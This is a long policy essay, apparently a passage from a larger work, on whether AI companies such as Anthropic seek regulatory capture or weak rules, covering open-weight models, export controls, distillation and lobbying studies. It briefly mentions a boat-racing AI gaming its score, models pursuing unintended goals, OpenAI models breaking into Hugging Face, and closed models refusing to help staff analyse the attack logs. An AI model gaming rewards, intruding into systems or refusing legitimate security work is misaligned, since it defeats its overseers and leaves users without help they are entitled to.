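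Supporters of selling chips to China say the sales spread American technology. Amodei likens this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. A harder objection to answer is that restrictions may push China to make its own chips sooner. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chipmaking before the controls began and still lags far behind.

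Kimi K3 came close to the best American models despite export controls. Anthropic says smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation keep Chinese developers close, though it grants that they have excellent researchers. That may be true, but it makes the policy hard to judge, because supporters can cite a wider gap as evidence that the controls work and a narrower one as a reason to tighten them.

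Distillation matters to Amodei because it lets a developer with fewer chips get more out of them. In a letter to senators in June 2026, Anthropic accused operators connected to Alibaba of distilling Claude. Gupta, a technology blogger, puts the total at 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts in 44 days. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which wouldn't look odd for an ordinary customer and may help explain how such an operation could run for weeks.

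Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distillation of this kind is illegal and to help American developers share information about it. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has gone further and threatened sanctions, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). How long such measures would delay Chinese developers depends on how much they rely on distillation. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, thinks distillation doesn't explain their whole lead in open models, because they also have strong researchers and substantial computing power.

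### Amodei's answer to the charge of capture

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, an investor, said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks, a Trump adviser and one of the podcast's hosts, repeated his accusation that Amodei's strategy is regulatory capture. Kahn (2026) describes the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

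Amodei replied on X that people in Silicon Valley treat regulation, capture and concentrated power as the same thing, but that the result depends on what the rules are. He argued that good institutions can spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than a mob does. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, likes to say that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn adds that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its regulations.

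Amodei also argues that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because the best models need enormous computing power. He thinks open weights help a little but mostly shift power to whoever owns the most chips, since even a free model needs chips to run. For example, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. But publishing the weights would let other companies host Kimi K3, so customers could choose between several suppliers, even if all of them were large.

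Amodei's most direct answer is that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour their challengers. The laws it has backed exempt smaller firms, and the testing it wants is stricter at the frontier. His third example is the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 employees of frontier companies among its signatories, including Amodei. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic would prefer a form of pacing that slows the best models while everyone behind them carries on.

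If the rules exempt small competitors, they are a poor way to raise rivals' costs. The strategy that Salop and Scheffman described works only if those competitors' costs go up, but the exemption leaves their costs unchanged while the dominant firm pays more.

Not all of Anthropic's rivals are small. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies were lobbying to make sure lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI also faced government reviews. Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier. There is a decent safety reason for this, since a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on whether another model can do more. A challenger's model next year could be as dangerous as today's best model, and would then need an equally strict test. Amodei can go easy on challengers without giving up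 safety only while their models are fairly harmless, which for hacking means a few months, going by the British measurements.

### Where OpenAI differs

According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, both OpenAI and Anthropic have been warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, wrote after Kimi K3 appeared that a world dominated by such models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". He later said he wasn't urging the government to discourage the use of Chinese AI.

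OpenAI has been friendlier to open weights in public than Anthropic. It publishes the weights of some of its models, and in 2025 it called the choice between open and closed "a false choice". Its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that he did not support a ban on Chinese open models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide". OpenAI and Google signed the July letter after first staying out. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

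The companies also differ over how much outside checking they would accept. Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he was open to mandatory testing before release but that the "right version matters a lot", according to notes thezvi collected in *AI #179 Part 2*. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill under which independent testers would examine models for catastrophic risks every six months and the results would become public. The state's attorney general could sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed that companies start by voluntarily showing models to a standards body up to 30 days before release, and that legal requirements follow if the tests prove reliable. Amodei supports this idea too.

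### How the measures help Anthropic

Everything on Amodei's list would also help a company that sells closed models. Chip controls weaken the Chinese developers who publish most of the best open-weight models. Action against distillation protects Claude from being copied cheaply, and testing would delay open releases and probably stop some of them. Anthropic's investors would also benefit greatly from the future the company hopes for in its May paper, in which a small number of American laboratories lead the field and Chinese AI firms don't compete for customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies".

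Amodei replies that he opposed the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly, a ban on Chinese models that officials were already considering. He also refused to sign a popular letter that his closest competitors had signed, though signing it would have done him no harm. This counts in his favour, but perhaps not by much. Most of the industry opposed a ban, and a company that expected to be blamed for one had good commercial reasons to distance itself from it.

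Advocates of open models have interests too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) notes that Nvidia sells more chips when more people train and run models, and that academics like him need open models for their research. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind. He is cynical about nearly everyone's motives, but calls the security and safety reasons "not invalid". He writes that safeguards can fail, but that leaving a pistol on the table is different from locking it in a cabinet.

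Anthropic's commercial interest is hardest to separate from its argument on distillation. Sequoia Capital observes that a Western developer may legally learn from a Chinese open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of their models' outputs. If Anthropic were worried only about China, it could license Claude's outputs to American developers. It could reasonably answer that when those developers publish their weights, Chinese companies can download the result the same day. But that answer doesn't apply to American rivals who keep their weights private, and the wish to protect Claude from competition is the more natural explanation for restricting them.

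## The case that safety warnings protect incumbents

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, thinks the main purpose of Anthropic's safety proposals is to protect the company from competition. In a speech in Paris that year, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might just want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Investors and computer scientists had already worked out most of the argument in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI regulation a serious prospect.

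### The critics and their interests

*Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023 by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that big AI companies should build as fast as they can but should not use false claims about risk to set up a government-protected cartel. Andreessen compared the dispute to Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, and Fortune (2023) reported in July that he had expanded on this in a podcast sponsored by his own firm. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, which would have to comply with any licensing rule.

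Jeremy Howard made the most careful version of the argument on July 10, 2023. He co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI and publishes free software for it. He had less money at stake than Andreessen, though his work depends on people being able to download and change models.

That October Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory Google Brain and runs a fund that starts AI companies, told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, so "they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* also quotes him calling this fear "a weapon for lobbyists". In a written statement to the Senate in December, though, Ng accepted that some people who spread such fears are sincere. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, answered Ng by pointing out that he had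 left Google to speak freely about the danger.

The same month that Ng made his accusation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" (Tech Newsday, *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*, 2023). Meta was giving away its Llama models at the time, so rules against open models would have hurt his employer. He kept making the argument after he left Meta to start his own company. "Do not regulate research and development," he said in remarks that the CFA Institute published in January 2026, because "you create regulatory capture by big tech". Loyalty to Meta can't explain those remarks, although the founder of a new AI company also benefits from light regulation.

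Sacks has the most awkward financial interests of the five. When he joined the government, he sold some holdings, including stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. He and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Ethics waivers let him work on AI policy, and a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis called them a sham. Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

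### From a warning to a smaller market

Critics argue that safety warnings lead to rules, that small firms and developers of open models can't comply with them, and that a few large companies end up with the market to themselves. They support some of these steps much better than others.

Safety warnings sometimes lead politicians to call for regulation. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used AI to carry out a large cyberattack with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun then accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into accepting rules that would disadvantage open models, as The Decoder reports in *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. The sequence is consistent with his theory, but also with a company reporting a real attack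 and a senator doing his job.

In *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the technology and regulatory adviser Eric Miller argued that only wealthy companies could afford independent safety tests. He wrote that Anthropic could hire people to handle complicated compliance rules, while "a ten-person start-up cannot". He compared this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones. In his account, customers of the firms that dropped out would end up paying Anthropic or a similar company for access.

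A fixed testing cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose a required test costs $2 million. A startup with $10 million in yearly revenue would spend a fifth of it on the test. Anthropic would spend about 0.003 percent, based on figures Kahn relays that put its revenue at an annual rate of about $65 billion in August 2026. But Miller doesn't estimate what a test would cost or mention that the laws Anthropic has backed exempt firms below a size threshold, which would pay nothing in this example.

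A better argument doesn't depend on cost. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper on frontier AI that wanted developers to meet safety standards before releasing a model. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. Howard argued that a model, like a computer or a pen, can do so many things that nobody can guarantee it will never cause harm, so a developer can only make promises about a restricted service built on top of it, such as ChatGPT. An open model could have the same training and data as an approved closed one and still fail the standards, because anyone could fine-tune it for something else.

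An exemption for small firms only postpones this problem, since a startup would face it too once it published a sufficiently capable model. Whether the problem arises depends on what the rule requires. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, which a company can do whether or not it publishes weights. The mandatory testing Amodei wants is much closer to what Howard had in mind.

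The critics mostly assume that rivals would then disappear. In 2023 they could only predict this, and none measured what a particular law would cost or how many firms it would cover. Open-weight developers have since come close to the frontier despite three years of warnings. Critics could fairly reply that this happened because the strictest proposals never became law.

### Why concentrated control might be the greater danger

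Safety advocates could accept everything so far and still say that preventing a catastrophe is worth losing some competition. Howard answers that concentrating control over AI could itself cause a catastrophe.

He thinks that if AI stops improving before it becomes dangerously powerful, strict licensing would be a shame but society could live with it. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he thinks licensing would leave the full models with a few companies and give everyone else a restricted service. People inside those companies could fine-tune the models, study their weights and use them to build better models, so the companies' lead would grow.

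Outsiders would then have a strong reason to get hold of the full models by training their own, stealing, bribing, or getting jobs at the companies or the agency that licensed them. Howard thought the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. The eventual winners might be more powerful than any state, and he argued that large gaps in power have historically led to violence and subservience.

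Instead, he wanted to give people open models and regulate dangerous uses. For example, anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and governments would secure laboratories and DNA printers. He admitted that securing every DNA printer would be a big job, but thought it smaller and less intrusive than policing the world's computers.

Part of Howard's argument undercuts his conclusion, because if thieves can copy a model as easily as he says, power won't stay with a few companies for long. He would answer that the copies would go first to the rich and the ruthless, which is plausible but makes theft as much of a problem as licensing. His case for open models also relies on most people being decent and using AI to protect each other. That is more reassuring about hacking than about biology, where Amodei expects attackers to outpace defenders.

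Howard also thought there was plenty of time, and cited a forecast that gave transformative AI less than a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2043. That view looked much less plausible by July 2026, when employees of the leading companies were asking the government to help pace increasingly automated AI development.

Two events that summer supported his broader worry. In June the US government imposed export controls after a dispute with Anthropic over a security flaw, and the company's Fable and Mythos models went offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios. The British government then began to assess how losing access to the leading American models would harm the country, Kahn reported. A copy of an open-weight model on a British server would have kept running. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial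 closed models. The models refused on security grounds, so the staff used open models on their own computers, Axios reported. Neither event came close to the tyranny Howard feared, but in both, people lost access to a tool at a bad moment because someone else controlled it.

LeCun has a related worry that doesn't depend on AI becoming so powerful. He argues that if governments restrict open models, a handful of American and Chinese companies will control the systems through which people get their information, and democracy and cultural diversity will suffer. "This is what keeps me up at night," he wrote, according to The Decoder. He can therefore call the extinction warnings nonsense and concentrated control dangerous without contradicting himself.

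### Sacks and Clark, October 2025

On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) said he was "deeply afraid" and compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but he said people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature".

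Clark gave reasons for his warning. In 2016 he and Amodei, then at OpenAI, had written about an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving its boat in circles and setting it on fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Clark thought newer models also pursued goals that weren't quite what their makers intended. The models had also begun to help write the software for their successors.

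Sacks responded on X the next day, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark's talk is poor evidence for this charge. He asked people to demand information from companies like his own, including data on jobs, users' mental health and models that misbehave, and he proposed no licences, mandatory tests or limits on open models. The passage that best supports Sacks is Clark's prediction that a public crisis would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". But that is a prediction about politics, and it would have been unwise to make it in public if it was part of a secret strategy.

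Sacks had a better basis for complaining about state regulation, since Anthropic had just helped pass SB 53 in California. But his claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation is hard to believe. States had passed more than 100 AI laws by that December, and most of them dealt with deepfakes or required disclosure, according to Michigan Public.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is the stronger point, because a company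 can value the startups that buy its model and still prefer that no new company train a competing one.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and costs far less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. American companies were already switching to Chinese open-weight models to save money, and with Kimi K3 they could do so without giving up much quality.

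Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government had been trying to restrict such models since the previous year. Officials had considered several measures:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence.
- Security agencies could publish a warning that discouraged companies from using the models.
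- An executive order could allow American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains, and had circulated draft rules.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation had stopped all four. Some of those officials had since left, and Kimi K3 gave the supporters of restrictions another chance.

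Sacks, who by then advised the White House from outside, wrote on X that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The most direct evidence for this is in the Axios report, where a source close to the administration said that leading AI laboratories or their allies approached it every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. If true, they were lobbying for what the critics fear. But this is one unnamed person's account, and "or their allies" could mean almost anyone. Amodei's denial that Anthropic ever advocated a ban could be true even if the source was right about somebody else.

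The administration soon settled on a narrower complaint. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation but called large-scale covert distillation unacceptable, and the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model this way. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) also reports a joint British and American evaluation, published on July 23, that found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. Fear of cyberattacks had helped revive the idea of a ban, but officials were now talking mainly about theft and competition with China. Safety warnings were therefore only part of what drove the proposed ban, which was the closest Washington came that summer to removing a major open-weight competitor.

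Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that China's government was also considering limits on exports of Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

### The open letter

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on July 24. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X, though Willison describes Microsoft as the company that shepherded it. The first version had 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and the total reached 235 by August 2. Amazon and SpaceX also signed.

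*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open-weight models could play the same role in AI as the open-source software of the 1980s, which now runs most of the internet. A hospital or factory could use a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needed one. It could also adapt the model and keep the improvements, so it wouldn't be stuck with one supplier. Competition would spread beyond model developers to chips, cloud computing and applications.

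On safety, they make a milder version of Howard's argument, that relying on a few closed models is itself dangerous. They want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is easier to accept for fraud than for a pandemic, where waiting for the harm to occur would be a serious mistake.

The signatories asked the government to provide more computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They did not mention China or Moonshot, or accuse anyone of regulatory capture. Readers made that accusation themselves when they noticed who hadn't signed.

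Anthropic was the only frontier developer that refused. Amodei said on July 27 that he opposed a ban but doubted the letter's claims about safety. His statement supported open models in general but asked for tests of the most capable ones. It was unlikely to change the minds of critics, who had already concluded that the company was defending its business.

The outcome was fairly favorable to open models. In early August the White House completed a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. Officials were still negotiating separately over the use of Chinese models.

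### "A DMV for AI"

Sacks returned to the subject in August, after Amodei used X to defend his approach to regulation. Sacks wrote that a regulator for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the US state offices that issue driving licences and are famous for long queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for testing and approval while China moved ahead without the same constraints.

This is a better argument than the one he made against Clark because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A slow regulator would delay new models even if Amodei were sincere. But it would delay Anthropic's models too, so it would protect the company only if rivals had to wait longer or couldn't afford to wait. Kahn answers that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that regulation is not the main reason the car industry has few companies. He accepts that big firms find compliance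 easier. He also points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

Kahn also quotes Sacks as writing that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side considers it "too powerful to centralize". The second view, which is also Howard's, fits poorly with an accusation of fear-mongering, because if AI is too powerful for a few companies to control, Clark had good reason to be afraid of it.

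### Who profits from open models

Defenders of the closed companies reply that the companies' critics are protecting businesses too. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, thinks some of the concern is genuine but that everyone who spoke out against a ban had a business interest in preventing it. Nvidia gains from any growth in the use of AI, and it also needs new customers because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on it less. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) explains that companies that run downloaded models on their own machines are good prospects because they have no in-house chips like Google's.

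Replit sells software-writing tools built on other companies' models, so it would benefit from lower model prices. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Replit and in at least two other original signatories, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Meta signed while keeping its best model, Muse Spark, closed.

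These interests vary. The longer list of signatories includes DoorDash, Pinterest, Siemens and Comcast, which mainly want good AI at a low price. Competition is supposed to serve customers like these, so their self-interest is closer to the public's than Nvidia's or Anthropic's is, although that doesn't make them good judges of biological risk.

It is harder to explain why OpenAI and Google signed, because cheap open models take business from both. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, having just had to work "very closely" with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, was worried about the government deciding which models companies could offer. Signing also required little, since the letter did not commit anyone to publish a model and OpenAI could keep warning policymakers about powerful open weights.

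## The case that the firms want weak rules, not strict ones

Howard, Sacks and the other critics of safety warnings mostly assume that the leading AI companies would do well under strict rules, but many people who want AI regulated suspect that the companies want weak ones. They think executives talk about danger partly to look like responsible experts, so that lawmakers will let them write rules that require little more than the companies already do.

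### Safety advocates and critics of corporate power

Some of these people are safety advocates, who think the warnings are true and the companies are too timid in acting on them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wrote in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that the leading companies say they are racing to build superhuman AI while many of them "actively hamper efforts to create any meaningful guardrails". In September 2026, Bengio told diplomats in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit their products could cause a catastrophe but have no convincing technical solution.

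Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team that August. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI smarter than people. He thinks competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much, an explanation that doesn't require anyone to be lying.

Critics of corporate power focus on how the companies now use personal data, copyrighted work, labour and their market power. Many think that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from these harms. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, describes "a swift and aggressive narrative attack" on regulation. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) goes much further and proposes an openly anti-capitalist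 AI policy, with democratic control over the technology's infrastructure.

Safety advocates and critics of corporate power could therefore judge the same law differently. If Congress required tough tests of whether AI models can help with biological weapons but did nothing about surveillance or working conditions, safety advocates would probably celebrate, while the critics might conclude that the companies were still regulated too lightly.

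The claim about crowding out is partly testable. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who encountered warnings of human extinction became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is decent evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislatures, where a committee that spends a session on pandemics has less time for everything else.

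### What 17 interviews found

In January and February 2024, before any American state had passed a law on frontier models, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staffers, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe. They showed each person a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. None of the interviewees then worked for a company developing general-purpose models.

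In 15 of the 17 interviews, the answer included agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions lawmakers consider. Companies told officials that regulation would make the US lose the race with China. They also published their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and some interviewees feared that any law would start from these policies. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

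Advocacy came up in thirteen interviews, in forms ranging from private meetings to dinners and panels. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. They add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, which is the core of the charge that the firms want weak rules.

Ten interviews covered influence over academics, who often need the companies' money and computing power. Nine covered control of information, and one European interviewee cited how little OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4. Seven covered influence through the news media, and seven covered influence through status. An employee of a European think tank thought some politicians adopted executives' opinions because they wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

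Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One, a think-tank executive, said AI developers weren't trying to keep competitors out this way because they weren't yet making money from their products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's yearly revenue is now in the tens of billions of dollars. The other, an economist, said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training already keeps newcomers out. This is still a good point about small startups, but a weaker one about Meta or Moonshot, which can pay for the training and might still lose from a rule on releases.

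Interviews like these are useful because most lobbying happens in private, and staffers who sat in the meetings know things that aren't in any public record. But the interviews can't show how much any channel of influence changed a law. The researchers also chose people for their expertise and through referrals, so 15 out of 17 doesn't mean that 88 percent of experts agree. The interviewees proposed 14 different goals for AI regulation and presumably would have disagreed about which laws were weak. Most did not believe that American policy was already captured.

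A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 methods of capture and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Of these, 75 were Reuters articles published around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025, and researchers had shared the other 25 in a private forum. The most common argument for treating the industry leniently was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15.

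These arguments are about growth, and a company that makes them either plays down danger or doesn't mention it. That fits ordinary lobbying against regulation better than it fits the view that fear is the industry's main political tool, whatever rules the fear is supposed to produce.

The totals deserve some caution, though. Birhane and colleagues use a much broader idea of capture than Wei and colleagues, and count a company's breach of copyright or privacy law as an instance. Two people read each article separately. At first they chose the same set of methods for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no method in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. Lobbying turned up in 40 percent of the articles from the forum but 3 percent of those from Reuters, so the totals depend heavily on which articles were chosen. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure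 how much capture occurs.

### Safety research as a reason to wait

A company can also use its safety work as an argument against laws. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) takes its framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that programmers can reduce the burden of a law by avoiding it or getting it changed.

Their examples of avoidance mostly concern data. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. They used encryption so that neither could read the other's customer records, but Google still learned which advertisements had worked. Companies that use encryption this way can argue that privacy law doesn't apply, because encrypted records don't identify anyone.

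AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level. These promises mean little unless the tests are reliable. But when governments propose to regulate, the companies say the science of testing is young. OpenAI called it "nascent" in comments to the US government in 2023. A year later, Amodei made the same point in Anthropic's response to SB 1047, the California bill that Bengio supported, calling it "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think this works as a loop in which the tests are good enough to justify self-regulation, their flaws justify more research, and the research makes self-regulation look more scientific.

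Both halves of the companies' position could be true. A company can replace a bad test within days, while a legislature that writes one into law may take years to remove it. But companies could keep making this argument indefinitely, because AI keeps changing and the science of testing it may always be young. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests fail, and their argument doesn't require it, since even an excellent test can be used as an excuse to put off a law.

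By June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory government tests, which counts against the idea that the immaturity of the science had only been an excuse for waiting. But Anthropic had by then spent several years developing its own tests, so a testing law would have demanded less of it than in 2024.

Companies that publish their models have used similar tactics, and their appeals to openness could be a pretext just as appeals to safety could. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, arguing that such software is important to innovation, and the final law exempts much of it. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open models in SB 1047.

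*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* uses a mathematical model of two firms, one that builds a general-purpose AI system and one that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, weak rules aimed mainly at the second firm can lead the two to invest less in safety than they would with no rules. Presumably the builder does less because it can count on its customer to do more. Suitable rules covering both firms can leave both better off.

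This is theory, with no data from real companies. But one of the Europeans Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about much the same arrangement, in which lobbyists get requirements moved from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them.

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues for caution about safety rules because the field has "enormous potential" for capture. A company could profit unjustly from a strict rule that ruins its rivals, or from a weak one that it can cite in its defence when sued. The warning therefore supports both the charge that AI companies want strict rules and the charge that they want weak ones. Metcalf also finds fault with several proposals for preventing capture.

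### Who should check the companies

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower AI development. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries accept common rules, and that the United States coordinate with China. He committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access immediately and suggested that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could supply the evaluators.

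Two commentators soon objected to letting AI executives design their own oversight. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but told readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The next day, Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing technology executives' manifestos, published *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepts that Amodei means what he says, but thinks Amodei's worries come second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, the proposals would make other companies adopt practices that Anthropic already has, and Anthropic would revise them if they got in its way.

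Amodei had compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors matter only because the law puts them there and the government can impose enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that if the evaluators earned that much, the money would come from people with a stake in Anthropic, and if they earned a fifth of it, they would sooner or later apply for jobs at the company. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

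Benton is a small counterexample because he left Anthropic to join METR. His move also shows how few people do this work and how often evaluators might end up checking former colleagues.

Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had already asked for mandatory tests. But Karpf is right that, until a law protects the evaluators Anthropic had promised to admit, the company can dismiss them. He would rather see existing law enforced, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

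Bengio responded with an open letter on October 8, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), asking safety-minded employees to quit. He told them that their work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic and described colleagues as resigned to the race and trying only to make their own part of it safe.

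Bengio complains that the companies' leaders describe the danger accurately and then carry on. He doesn't accuse the companies of asking for weak rules, and writes that he doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time "even while the companies ask for it". He admits that for years he played down the risks of his own research because he wanted to continue it. The same habit could lead people at an AI company to prefer mild rules without meaning to deceive anyone.

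The obvious objection is that a company will be less careful once its most careful employees leave. Bengio concedes that insiders have information and resources that nobody outside can match, but he thinks staying has not worked. He also has something to gain, because his nonprofit, LawZero, is looking for researchers. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

### How the two accusations can be tested

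The rules a company lobbies for should depend on whether it wants to shut out rivals or to be left alone. Shutting out rivals takes rules strict enough that they can't easily comply with or ignore them, whereas a company that wants to be left alone needs weak rules.

| What a company does | If it wants to shut out rivals | If it wants mild rules for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a licence or government test before release | Expected | Surprising, unless it hopes to design the test |
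| Asks lawmakers to exempt small developers | Surprising | Neutral |
| Prefers voluntary promises to a law | Surprising, since rivals can ignore them | Expected |
| Tries to remove audits and fines from a bill | Surprising, if they would hurt rivals more | Expected |
| Supports a law requiring what it already does | Expected, if rivals don't do it yet | Expected |
| Asks Congress to override state laws | Depends on how strict the federal law is | Expected, if the federal law is weak |

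To test whether the companies want weak rules, a researcher would compare a bill before and after the lobbyists saw it, and compare what executives say in public with what their staff say in private. Testing whether the companies are protecting their position would instead mean looking for attempts to widen a law's coverage, and for competitors who gave up because of it.

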